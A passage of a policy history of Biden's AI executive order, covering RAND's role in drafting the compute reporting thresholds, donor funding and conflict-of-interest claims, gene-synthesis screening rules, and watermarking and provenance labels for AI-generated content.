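Other groups were making similar proposals without that number. In May, OSTP had asked the public for advice on national priorities for AI. Fist, Depp and Withers (2023), who worked at CNAS, a Washington think tank, replied on 20 July. Their *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* recommended that the government set compute thresholds, track the data centres able to train the most advanced models, and require those centres to check who their biggest customers were.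 The three wanted officials to choose the thresholds with help from the experts building the models, and warned that better algorithms would make any threshold out of date.

Companies also took part in this discussion. In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) published the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as universities and think tanks. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that scholars and AI laboratories had supported a compute threshold, and describes the order's threshold as the first to take effect anywhere.

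*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), published the same month as the order, suggested starting at a lower threshold, the amount of compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) put these amounts at about 2.2 × 10^25 and 3.9 × 10^24 operations. The order's threshold of 10^26 was therefore about 4.5 times the GPT-4 figure and 26 times the Claude 2 figure. The 2024 paper also called 10^26 "arbitrary".

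The figure is round, so it is poor evidence of who wrote the order. It is the first power of ten above GPT-4's estimated compute, and two people who wanted a simple limit above all existing models could easily have chosen it independently. The order's networking condition for clusters, 100 gigabits per second, is less obvious and would be a better clue. But neither Alstott in his testimony nor Matheny in his spoken statement mentioned it or the cluster limit of 10^20 operations per second. Nobody has publicly identified the source of those two numbers.

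Matheny's June statement is better evidence. In it, he asked for reports to the government on clusters, training runs and finished models, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Section 4.2 of the order covers the same three subjects and uses the same threshold. RAND had therefore publicly proposed the core of the reporting rule four months before Biden signed the order, although White House staff could have been working on the same idea before June.

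### Testing Cruz's "all six"

On 13 September 2024, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations Alstott had made to the Senate subcommittee.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners of clusters with, for example, more than 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check the identity of customers running very large computations | Made owners report clusters above 10^20 operations per second; told Commerce to propose rules on foreign cloud customers | Reporting adopted with a higher limit; customer checks weakened; security duty absent |
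| Make developers protect models from theft, perhaps above 10^26 training operations | Made developers above 10^26 report how they protected their models | Number adopted; duty weakened |
| Have independent assessors review the most advanced models before, during and after training, and possibly hold back unsafe ones | Made developers report the results of red-team tests | Independent review and power to delay absent |
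| Create a safe harbour where companies and government can share safety problems | Created no general safe harbour | Absent |
| Make sellers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that produce it, check their customers | Told OSTP to encourage customer screening, and research agencies to make it a condition of funding | Weakened |
| Require screening of DNA orders above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Put screening of sequences in the same OSTP framework, with no set length | Weakened |

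The order did not adopt any of the six in full. Cruz's claim is true only if "captures" means that the order dealt with a subject Alstott had raised, and even then the order left out the safe harbour. The order set up an AI safety advisory board at Homeland Security that could recommend ways to respond to incidents, but did not protect companies that admitted to problems.

The most important difference, shown in the third row, is the power to block a release. Alstott compared his proposed assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, and he would have let the assessors stop a model from being released until its developer had fixed it. Under the order, companies only had to report their test results. The order came closest to Alstott's idea when it told Homeland Security to study whether AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction and to recommend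 how to regulate the models concerned, which left the question of safety reviews to a later president or Congress.

The two cluster limits are also further apart than they look. Alstott's example of 10,000 H100 chips would have reached only a tenth to two-fifths of the order's limit, depending on how the chips' speed is measured. A company could have built a cluster several times bigger without reporting it.

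Matheny's June testimony would have supported Cruz's case better because it matches the reporting rule more closely. Still, the order left out Matheny's suggestion of research into controls built into AI chips that would prevent anyone from training large models without safeguards. He also wanted to introduce customer checks through the government's contracts with cloud companies, but the drafters built on an order about foreign users of American cloud services that Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. This part of Biden's order therefore drew at least as much on Trump's order as on RAND.

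The weaker wording has two likely explanations. First, Alstott was addressing senators, who could pass a law requiring safety reviews or protecting companies from liability, whereas the president could use only powers Congress had already granted. Second, White House staff or the departments may have considered some of his ideas too strict. The two explanations have different implications for RAND's influence, because under the first, its staff may have accepted the legal limits and drafted the weaker duties themselves.

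The timing also makes it harder to measure Alstott's influence from his testimony. He testified only 41 days before Biden signed the order, when White House staff had been working on the text for months. If RAND had already sent them drafts, Alstott was probably telling senators what he had told the White House. He may also have known which of his ideas the staff liked.

### What RAND is said to have written

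Much of what the public knows about RAND's drafting comes from a December 2023 Politico article by Brendan Bordelon. In his letter, Cruz cited Bordelon's reporting that Alstott and other RAND employees had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4, on safety and security. Cruz also wrote that Matheny had admitted, days before the signing, that RAND had helped draft the order.

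According to the letter, a RAND spokesperson described its part more modestly, saying it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz called this an attempt to minimise RAND's work, but both descriptions may be accurate. RAND could have sent long drafts that White House staff treated as initial recommendations and then rewrote. Comparing RAND's documents with the final order would show how much of its wording survived.

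It is also not known who, if anyone, asked for the drafts. If Reed's team or the NSC staff commissioned them, RAND was doing what think tanks often do for governments that lack specialists. RAND runs four research centres for the federal government, one for Homeland Security and three for the Defense Department, so officials had good reason to ask it for help. If RAND sent its drafts unasked, it was acting more like an advocate. In either case, the White House could accept or reject the text.

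Cruz asked RAND to explain its part in detail and to identify employees who had advised the government on the order. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) reports that he also asked for a list of meetings. These requests were sensible, and the answers would help settle the question of authorship. But much of the rest of the letter was about an alleged plan to censor Americans, which has little to do with section 4.2. The tests that companies had to report concerned dangers such as biological weapons, not political opinions. Cruz also wrote that officials could monitor every company even considering building an AI model, although the duty on developers covered only the largest general models and some biological ones.

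The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, noted in 2026 that the order had only two main categories of regulation for AI and cloud companies. RAND's reported drafting matters because it concerned the section that contained both.

### The money

Open Philanthropy, a charity now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funded a large share of the research in Washington on the risks of advanced AI. CSET, where Buchanan had worked, relied almost entirely on its funding and received $97 million from it between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

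Open Philanthropy made two gifts to RAND in 2023. The first, in April, was $5.5 million for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation*. The second was $10.5 million in October, the month Biden signed the order. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* (2023), Matheny could spend it at his discretion, and he divided it among several projects, including a new centre to study China. Open Philanthropy later gave another $6 million, which Matheny assigned to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. In his letter, Cruz identifies Alstott as the director of a RAND centre with nearly the same name.

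None of the gifts' stated purposes was to draft an executive order. But Matheny could spend the gifts as he liked, and one of the projects was a fund to produce information for policymakers, so some of the money may have paid for work on the order.

Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with knowledge of AI in federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND. Cruz wrote that Matheny sat on its board. This connected Open Philanthropy to the supply of staff as well as research, but Cruz named no Horizon fellow who had worked on the order.

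The money is more controversial because of ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was a major investor in the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. According to Cruz, who cited a September 2023 Anthropic press release, Matheny was one of five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company. Another RAND adviser, Tasha McCauley, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023.

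Matheny's position on the trust is a more serious concern than the grants. He ran an organisation that was helping to write rules for developers of the largest models while he helped oversee one of those developers. Cruz did not claim that Matheny owned shares in Anthropic or that he had changed a provision in its favour. But a government that takes drafting help from someone in that position should disclose it before issuing the rules.

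Cruz overstated the connection when he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. It was a separate organisation whose main donor, Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He did this about two years after Biden signed the order, so the transfer doesn't resolve questions about a conflict in 2023.

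### Staff on loan

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and non-profits for jobs that need unusual skills. Their employers usually keep paying their salaries and benefits. Cruz wrote to several federal agencies about the practice in 2024, arguing there were "reasonable concerns" that AI fellows were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders.

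In April 2026, the Washington Examiner reported on documents about Buchanan's appointment that it had obtained through freedom of information requests. Matheny, who worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, had used the Act to bring Buchanan in from CSET and asked him to help with AI policy. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan, and the government reimbursed it at the end of each month.

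This reimbursement weakens the case that a donor was paying for a White House adviser. Open Philanthropy had supported the centre where Buchanan worked, but taxpayers covered his salary and benefits while he was in government. The documents concern his arrival, about two years before the order and well before ChatGPT, and do not show who proposed or wrote any part of the order. The Examiner's headline that a nonprofit "shaped" policy is therefore an interpretation of his background and later work.

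An earlier case at OSTP involved a closer financial connection. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described a Politico report that Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid an OSTP employee who later became the office's chief of staff, and had similar arrangements for other OSTP staff. Schmidt had large investments in AI. Winters works for the privacy group EPIC, which was critical of the industry's influence, so the objection to such arrangements did not come only from Republicans.

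Buchanan told the Examiner that he had complied with all legal and ethics rules and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He pointed out that Congress had passed the Act to bring technical academics into government and that Trump had also used it to hire AI experts. His reply is a good answer to the charge that someone else was giving him orders, but it doesn't address the concern that a donor had helped decide which experts were available to the White House.

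The government had few other ways to find those experts quickly, because AI companies could pay far more than a department and ordinary federal hiring is slow. Matheny had recommended a similar solution in his March 2023 testimony, asking for more short-term and part-time federal appointments for AI experts from the private sector. His proposal would have given the government more expertise but also more conflicts of interest to manage.

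### Did the donors get what they wanted?

The grants, the loan and Matheny's positions are documented. RAND's help with the order is also well supported, though its extent is uncertain. The claims that donors directed the policy and that officials wrote it to enrich Anthropic are inferences from those facts.

Buchanan's views do not fit that inference well, because he published his argument about computing power in 2020, before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. CSET had been taking Open Philanthropy's money since 2019, so the timing does not show that he was free of the charity's influence. But it does suggest that donors more likely supported people who already agreed with them than paid anyone to change their mind. The Examiner acknowledges this possibility. Open Philanthropy's reasons for its first gift to RAND also support this explanation, since Matheny's earlier work at IARPA, CSET and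 the White House had impressed the charity.

It is also hard to see what Anthropic gained from the reporting rule. Cruz argued that the order would protect powerful, established AI companies. A rule can do that if it burdens newcomers more than it burdens larger rivals, but most start-ups would not have reached any of section 4.2's thresholds. They would have had nothing to file, while Anthropic would have had to answer the government's questions. Alstott's plan for independent reviews, which the order left out, might have done more to protect large companies, because they could more easily withstand the delay.

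The chip controls are a better example for the critics. They make it harder for Chinese companies to compete with American ones, and Anthropic, which had an obvious commercial interest in keeping them, urged the Trump administration to do so in a 2025 letter. But Anthropic's support came more than two years after Sullivan and his colleagues had approved the controls, and the government could not have satisfied both Anthropic and Nvidia, a far bigger company that stood to lose sales.

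A more modest version of the charge, that donors can affect policy without giving instructions, is convincing. Open Philanthropy spent heavily on people and institutions concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, so the White House could find well-prepared advisers on that subject when it suddenly needed them. Groups worried about other harms had to compete for attention with much better-funded researchers.

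The drafters left bias out of the tests that companies had to report. A critic might attribute that choice to the donors' priorities, but it could equally reflect the law, because the Defense Production Act would have been a poor legal basis for questions about discrimination.

### Where the officials went

Many officials who worked on Biden's AI policy now have jobs where that experience is valuable. Buchanan went to SAIS, Johns Hopkins University's international affairs school, and also advises AI companies, including Anthropic. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) argues that hiring such people is one way the industry pursues lax regulation and lucrative contracts. Dardari wrote it for the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government.

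Officials who expect to work for a company later may go easy on it while they are in government, even if nobody has offered them anything. Once hired, they can also help the company with their contacts and knowledge of how the government works. Both possibilities are hard to prove or rule out because neither requires a secret agreement.

The broader figures do not suggest that the AI industry hired most of the team. The online magazine Pirate Wires looked at 35 former Biden staff who had dealt with AI and found that most of the leading ones had gone to universities and think tanks, though some had joined AI companies. Reed went back to working at Common Sense Media. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* studied 27 former chief AI officers from federal agencies and found in October 2026 that the job had mostly reinforced their existing careers. The comparison is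 loose because those officers managed the government's own use of AI and did not necessarily work on the order.

An official's later job at an AI company is weak evidence of their motives in office, because someone who understands advanced AI and how Washington works will interest these companies whatever policy they supported. A provision that an official had softened for a future employer would be stronger evidence, but none of the critics has identified one in the reporting rule.

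### Credit for the reporting rule

Technical advisers, including Buchanan, raised the issue, but researchers inside AI companies had supplied much of the evidence that computing power mattered. By mid-2023, think tanks were urging the government to monitor it. Matheny then publicly proposed mandatory reports and the 10^26 figure. The White House may have had the same plan by June, since he and Alstott had former colleagues there and could share their ideas without a congressional hearing.

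RAND supplied some of the draft text, and White House staff and the departments turned it into an order the president could lawfully sign. Nobody has publicly said who put 10^26 into the draft. Political leaders had the final say on it, but they probably decided whether to require reports and left the number to their advisers. Independent safety reviews would have been a much bigger political decision, and the administration did not go as far on those as Alstott wanted. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then had to turn the threshold into a working survey, as it had turned the NSC staff's case for chip controls into binding rules for exporters.

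## Gene-synthesis screening and the lower limit for biological models

Biologists had been discussing checks on synthetic DNA for about twenty years when RAND's Jeff Alstott asked senators for them in September 2023. Section 4.4 of the order took up the idea as a defence against people who might use AI to make a biological weapon. Section 4.2 set a much lower reporting threshold for AI models trained mainly on biological data than for other models. The Trump administration issued a stricter version of the DNA checks in November 2026, but the reporting threshold for biological models ended with the order.

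### Why DNA suppliers matter

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order. A customer sends a sequence, written in the four letters that stand for DNA's chemical units, and the company makes the matching molecule. In 2002, scientists in New York State built a working poliovirus from a published sequence and mail-order DNA, without starting from a live virus. In 2018, a Canadian team published a way to build horsepox, a much larger virus related to smallpox. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that many specialists had thought this infeasible.

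AI could make it easier to produce a dangerous pathogen in two ways. A chatbot could help a novice choose a pathogen, find the materials and solve problems in the laboratory. A specialised design tool could help an expert invent a dangerous sequence that no database contains. In both cases somebody still has to turn the sequence into physical DNA, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes this step as the main point at which others can intervene. However, DNA synthesis is not the only route to a pathogen, and producing a virus from the DNA takes much more work.

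### How screening works

The supplier first confirms the buyer's identity and looks for warning signs, such as an odd method of payment or a purpose that does not fit the buyer's job. Software then compares the ordered sequence with databases of known organisms. Under guidance that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued in 2010, the software also had to translate the DNA into proteins in all six possible ways and compare those too. If the closest match was a regulated pathogen or toxin, the supplier had to ask what the order was for. If the answer did not resolve the concern, the guidance advised calling the FBI.

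The minimum length for screening matters because a buyer can join short pieces of DNA into longer ones. In 2006 a Guardian reporter had 78 letters of the smallpox genome sent to a house in London. The 2010 guidance asked suppliers to catch dangerous stretches of 200 letters or more, so they could have missed a piece that short. HHS agreed with critics that 200 was arbitrary. A shorter minimum catches more, but short stretches are more likely to match something harmless, and each false alarm takes up an expert's time. As DNA became cheaper, that time made up a growing share of the cost of an order.

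HHS proposed a minimum of 50 letters in April 2022. It published its final guidance, HHS (2023), on 13 October 2023, 17 days before Biden signed the order. Alstott also gave 50 as an example, but HHS had already been using the figure for 17 months, so the figure is not evidence of RAND's influence.

### Section 4.4 and the research money

The HHS guidance was voluntary. Section 4.4 gave OSTP 180 days to establish a framework that would "encourage" suppliers to adopt "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. OSTP had to set criteria for identifying dangerous sequences and find a way to verify that suppliers' screening worked. NIST would draft technical specifications with the industry, and Homeland Security would develop ways to stress-test the suppliers' systems. The section also required a National Academies study of how AI could increase or reduce biological risks.

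No statute let the president make every DNA company screen its orders, but he controlled the terms of research grants. The Biden administration told every agency that funds life-science research to make its grant recipients buy DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. Agencies had 180 days from the framework's publication to do this, and Sullivan and Prabhakar were to keep the agencies' rules consistent. A supplier could ignore the framework, but it would lose those customers. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, had found that such customers made up a very large share of the American market.

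The drafters tied government funding to the use of compliant suppliers, a method that a federal advisory board on biosecurity had recommended in December 2006.

### The limit of 10^23 operations

Section 4.2 required reports on any model trained "using primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 10 billion parameters would reach this limit after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens. At the prices in Jack Clark's estimate for the general threshold, the run would cost about $100,000, which a university laboratory with a good grant could afford.

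The order does not explain why it set the lower limit for biological models where it did. Models of DNA and proteins are much smaller than the models behind chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed all of them, and the drafters presumably wanted a limit that the largest of them could reach. The clause fits badly with the rest of its section, because a model that only handles proteins hardly meets the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. But the interim limit applied to "any model" that exceeded it, so a developer could have argued about whether it had to report such a model.

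At least one model had already passed the limit. In July 2023 researchers at the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University described xTrimoPGLM, a protein model with 100 billion parameters. They trained it on about a trillion tokens, using 6 × 10^23 operations. Commerce could hardly have made a Chinese laboratory file a report. But in June 2024 the American start-up EvolutionaryScale released ESM3, whose largest version also passed the limit, taking about 10^24 operations to train.

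### Who pressed for screening

Government staff were already working on the subject under Trump. OSTP began a review of the 2010 guidance in 2018, and after it stalled, HHS restarted it in August 2020. Matthew Sharkey, the official named as the contact for the 2023 guidance, co-wrote the history by Epstein and colleagues, which makes that account well informed but not detached.

Some members of Congress connected screening with AI before most of the White House did. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, wrote to OSTP and the national security adviser about AI and biosecurity on 25 October 2022, five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In July 2023 she and Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill on gene synthesis, days after two other senators introduced their own.

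Anthropic was the most outspoken AI company about biological risks. In July 2023, Dario Amodei told the Senate that AI could already fill in some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, though "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that it would fill in all of them within two or three years. Fox News reported that Amodei also said Anthropic had briefed officials, "all of whom found the results disquieting".

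### The box of test tubes

Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, gave one of these briefings in spring 2023. He ran Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that had been testing AI models for their developers since February 2023, according to his *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023). To show officials what a chatbot could teach its users, he carried a small black box onto the White House grounds. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients for a possible pandemic pathogen, as Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) recounts. Bloomberg's podcast episode *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* dates the visit to April and places it in a building next to the White House.

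*Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024), a chemist's blog post, quotes more of the article. According to the article, Anthropic had let Casagrande brief the government on his findings, its model Claude had suggested the pathogen and given tips on buying the materials, and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, bought the DNA. MIT Media Lab's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, which reproduces part of a 2026 New York Times report, gives a different version, in which Esvelt himself asked ChatGPT for instructions and packed the tubes, and a colleague took them to the meeting.

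The two versions agree on the box, the tubes, Esvelt's role and the meeting, so the briefing almost certainly took place. They differ on which chatbot was used and who questioned it. The two men may have used both chatbots, but nobody has said so. The difference matters for assessing company influence, because only in Bloomberg's version was the demonstration based on work for an AI developer.

The blogger thought the DNA had fooled people who were not scientists. This is fair as a comment on the AI, since the tubes were harmless without skilled laboratory work, which the officials did not see anyone do. But the box did show that a buyer could obtain the ingredients without much trouble, which is the weakness screening is meant to fix. Bloomberg says the stunt alarmed officials. None of these accounts names anyone in the room or connects the meeting to any sentence in the order.

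### How strong the evidence was

In 2023 the case that AI had increased biological risk rested mostly on expert judgement, demonstrations and company tests that the public could not see. Alstott told the Senate that existing models could already help non-state actors with attacks that would cause pandemics, but his short statement gave no experimental results. CSET, Buchanan's old research centre, was more careful. It found that both novices and experts could cause biological harm without AI, and that how much difference AI made depended on the scenario. Open Philanthropy funded both CSET and RAND, so its funding did not consistently lead to alarming conclusions.

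The evidence is stronger now. By summer 2025, OpenAI judged that its models were close to a "high" level of biological capability, its term for a significant increase in existing risks of severe harm. That October, Microsoft researchers described using AI to design digital versions of thousands of toxins that screening software missed, and then patching the gaps. In August 2026, *Science* published work in which researchers used AI to engineer new viruses that infect only bacteria. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reports these findings and says that scientists still disagree about how serious the danger is and how soon it might arrive. Laboratory work remains a major obstacle for an attacker, though companies are trying to automate it.

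Microsoft's result matters most for screening, because software that looks for resemblance to known threats can miss a protein that does the same harm with a different sequence. One response is to mark what design tools produce. Google DeepMind has built a prototype watermark for AI-generated proteins that does not impair their function, according to *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. A watermark helps only if the designer uses a tool that adds one.

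### From the 2024 framework to the 2026 policy

OSTP released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024, the Monday after the deadline. The framework gave researchers until April 2025 to comply, and suppliers had only to attest that they were following the rules. In September 2024, OSTP narrowed the definition of a dangerous sequence to genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The April version had included anything unique to a regulated organism. NIST and Homeland Security had still not produced the specifications and stress tests when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

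The revocation left the framework in doubt because the order was its legal foundation. But the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department had already adopted the framework, and it was still on a government website in May 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. On 5 May, nine days after researchers were due to start complying, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on biological research, which required OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025) shows that the new order kept the phrase "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable".

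The White House issued the replacement policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Former officials told reporters that Biden's White House had ended with as many as 30 people working on biological security, and that at times under Trump nobody there worked on it full-time. An official replied that Biden's policy had been inadequate despite all those staff. Both complaints have some merit, because the replacement was late but also stricter.

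| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum length screened | 200 letters, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 letters |
| Proof that screening works | Supplier's own attestation | NIST tests the screening systems |
| Benchtop machines that make DNA | Seller checks the buyer | Machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |

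According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, researchers who break the new rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, a year after the old framework would have introduced the 50-letter minimum.

The policy still covers only people who take federal money. Trump's 2025 order had aimed to reach private research too, which *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* puts at an estimated 25% of American work on human pathogens. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, gives three specialists' reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get the money. Esvelt worried that a buyer could still split an order among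 several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in laboratories.

### Why screening outlasted the compute reports

At the federal level, gene-synthesis screening has clearly done better than the compute reports, which have not been replaced. Screening lost about a year and a half, then returned with tests and penalties.

HHS had been issuing guidance on gene-synthesis screening since 2010, so revoking the executive order did not remove the idea or the people who knew how to apply it. Republicans could also support screening as a matter of biological security. Five of them joined five Democrats in a 2024 letter asking the White House for mandatory standards, and Trump's AI Action Plan included screening, as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, notes. The legal basis was also simpler, because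 the government could set conditions on what researchers buy when it funds their work, without stretching the Defense Production Act to cover screening.

The industry's attitude probably mattered as much. Large DNA companies already screened their orders and were losing business to rivals that did not, so a common rule suited them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in signing a letter for mandatory screening. The requirement would bind the DNA manufacturers, not the AI companies. Congress has not yet passed one, though both chambers have bipartisan bills that would cover private buyers.

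### Who was responsible for screening

Scientists raised the issue, starting with the poliovirus experiment, and Eshoo, Casagrande, Esvelt and Anthropic connected it to AI in 2022 and 2023. The main proposals also came from technical people. The advisory board suggested the funding condition in 2006, and HHS staff settled on 50 nucleotides. Nobody has said who proposed the limit of 10^23 operations.

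It is also not known who wrote section 4.4, but it relied heavily on work that HHS was about to publish. An interagency committee under the White House wrote the framework. Biden decided to make voluntary advice a condition of funding, which earlier presidents could have done at any time since 2006. Trump then decided to replace the framework but keep the condition.

OSTP and the funding agencies completed most of the work the order assigned them. NIST and Homeland Security were responsible for testing whether screening worked, but they did not finish. NIST is now responsible for that testing again, and the new policy makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding".

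## Labelling AI-generated content

Reporters credited Biden himself with making labels for AI-generated content a priority. His aides said he was alarmed by faked pictures and voices. Section 4.5 of the order assigned the work on labelling to federal agencies and required nothing of the companies whose software can make the fakes.

### What alarmed the president

Reed told Boak and O'Brien that Biden had seen the faked images of himself and his dog and some bad AI poetry, and had heard software copy a voice from three seconds of speech and turn it into an entirely fake conversation. The reporters write that the possibility of false images and sounds led Biden to prioritise labelling "anything produced by AI". He also worried about older Americans getting calls from scammers who sounded like relatives.

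One weekend at Camp David, the president's country retreat, Biden and Reed watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, which Reed said gave Biden more to worry about. In its opening minutes, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills the crew. The film can hardly have started the work on labels, because it reached cinemas on 12 July 2023, only nine days before the companies announced their promise, and Anne Neuberger of the NSC staff had been pressing them for watermarks since April. Labels also would not stop a machine that escapes human control, as the Entity does.

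All this comes from aides who had reason to portray the president as engaged, but the detail about copying a voice from a three-second recording can be traced further. Tristan Harris's group had told Reed about it that spring. Reed may have passed the example on to Biden, in which case outside experts supplied part of the president's alarm.

SecurityWeek reported that the EU commissioner Thierry Breton also brought up watermarks with Sam Altman of OpenAI on a visit to San Francisco in June 2023.

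### Hidden marks and signed records

A digital watermark is information hidden in the content itself, for example in slight changes to an image's pixels. People cannot see it, but the right software can detect it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Google uses. After a model generates an image, a neural network adds the watermark, and a matching network can look for it later. By October 2025, Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames.

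Gowal and colleagues tested a version that Google offers to partners. They set the detector to wrongly flag one unmarked image in a thousand, so a platform checking ten million genuine photographs would wrongly flag about 10,000. They then changed the colours of marked images, added noise, compressed them and altered their geometry. The detector recognised 99.7% of marked images after the harshest version of each edit, and 98.1% after harsh combinations of edits. The best competing system scored 83.4% and 56.0%. Google was testing its own product against everyday changes, and the researchers concede that perfect security against deliberate attacks is impossible.

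Independent results are less favourable to watermarks in general. In *WARP*, Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) tested 32 watermarking methods against 34 attacks. Many of the methods survived moderate compression and small crops, but none survived every attack.

A signed record is a note attached to a file. It can state which camera or AI system made the file, when, and whether anyone has edited it. The main standard, Content Credentials, comes from C2PA, a coalition of technology and media organisations. A cryptographic signature lets software detect tampering with the record, which is more conclusive than a watermark detector's estimate. But a valid signature does not make the content true, and *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) notes that the standard's designers did not build it to determine authenticity. Someone can still put a false caption on a genuine, properly signed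 photograph.

Signed records are also easy to lose. A screenshot does not include the record, and some social media sites remove it during upload, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026). *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that deterring removal would require treating files without a record as suspicious, which is reasonable only if nearly all legitimate files have one. One remedy is to add a watermark containing a pointer to the record, so that software can find it again.

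In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to these signals in practice. On 21 September 2026 they used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted the files on four platforms and checked for automatic labels a day later.

| Platform | Uploads labelled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
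| YouTube (videos only) | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |

The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%), although 15 of the 17 files carried signals that software could read. When the researchers downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could detect. A platform that strips signals from a file also makes it harder for the next platform to label that file.

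### The promise and the order

The voluntary commitments of July 2023 let companies label AI-generated content with watermarks, signed provenance records or both. The companies also agreed to build tools for checking whether a file came from their systems. The label should identify the service or model, but it did not have to identify the user.

Besides defining the models it covered narrowly, the promise applied only to systems introduced after a company had developed its watermarking system. It set no deadline for developing one, so a company that never finished its watermark would not have had to mark anything.

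| | July commitment | Section 4.5 of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | The companies | Commerce, OMB and other agencies |
| What the labels would cover | Sound and images from the companies' new public systems | Official government content, synthetic or not |
| Task | Develop marks or records, and tools to check for them | Report on methods, write guidance, then direct agencies |
| Deadline | None | 240 days, then 180, then another 180 |

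The Biden administration gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report to the head of OMB and the national security adviser on ways to authenticate, label and detect content. The report also had to cover ways to stop AI from producing sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. Commerce then had 180 days to turn the report into guidance, and OMB had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label and authenticate what they publish.

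Those periods add up to 600 days. If everyone had used the full time, OMB would have issued its instructions on 21 June 2025, five months after Biden's term ended. Developers of the largest models had to start reporting within 90 days. Biden's concern may have led to labelling being included in the order, but labelling was not among the order's most urgent tasks.

### Why the duty fell on agencies

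Executive Order 14110 probably did not require companies to label AI-generated content for legal reasons. No statute let Biden impose such a requirement. The Defense Production Act let him demand information about AI models, but not changes to products. A compulsory label might also have drawn a free-speech challenge, since courts limit the government's power to make companies publish statements. But the president could tell his own agencies how to present their videos and press releases.

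In its fact sheet, which Keegan and colleagues annotated for The Markup, the White House promised that agencies would "set an example for the private sector". The order also told the council that writes federal purchasing rules to consider taking the guidance into account. That could eventually have affected companies that sell to the government, but the council only had to consider it and was free to change nothing.

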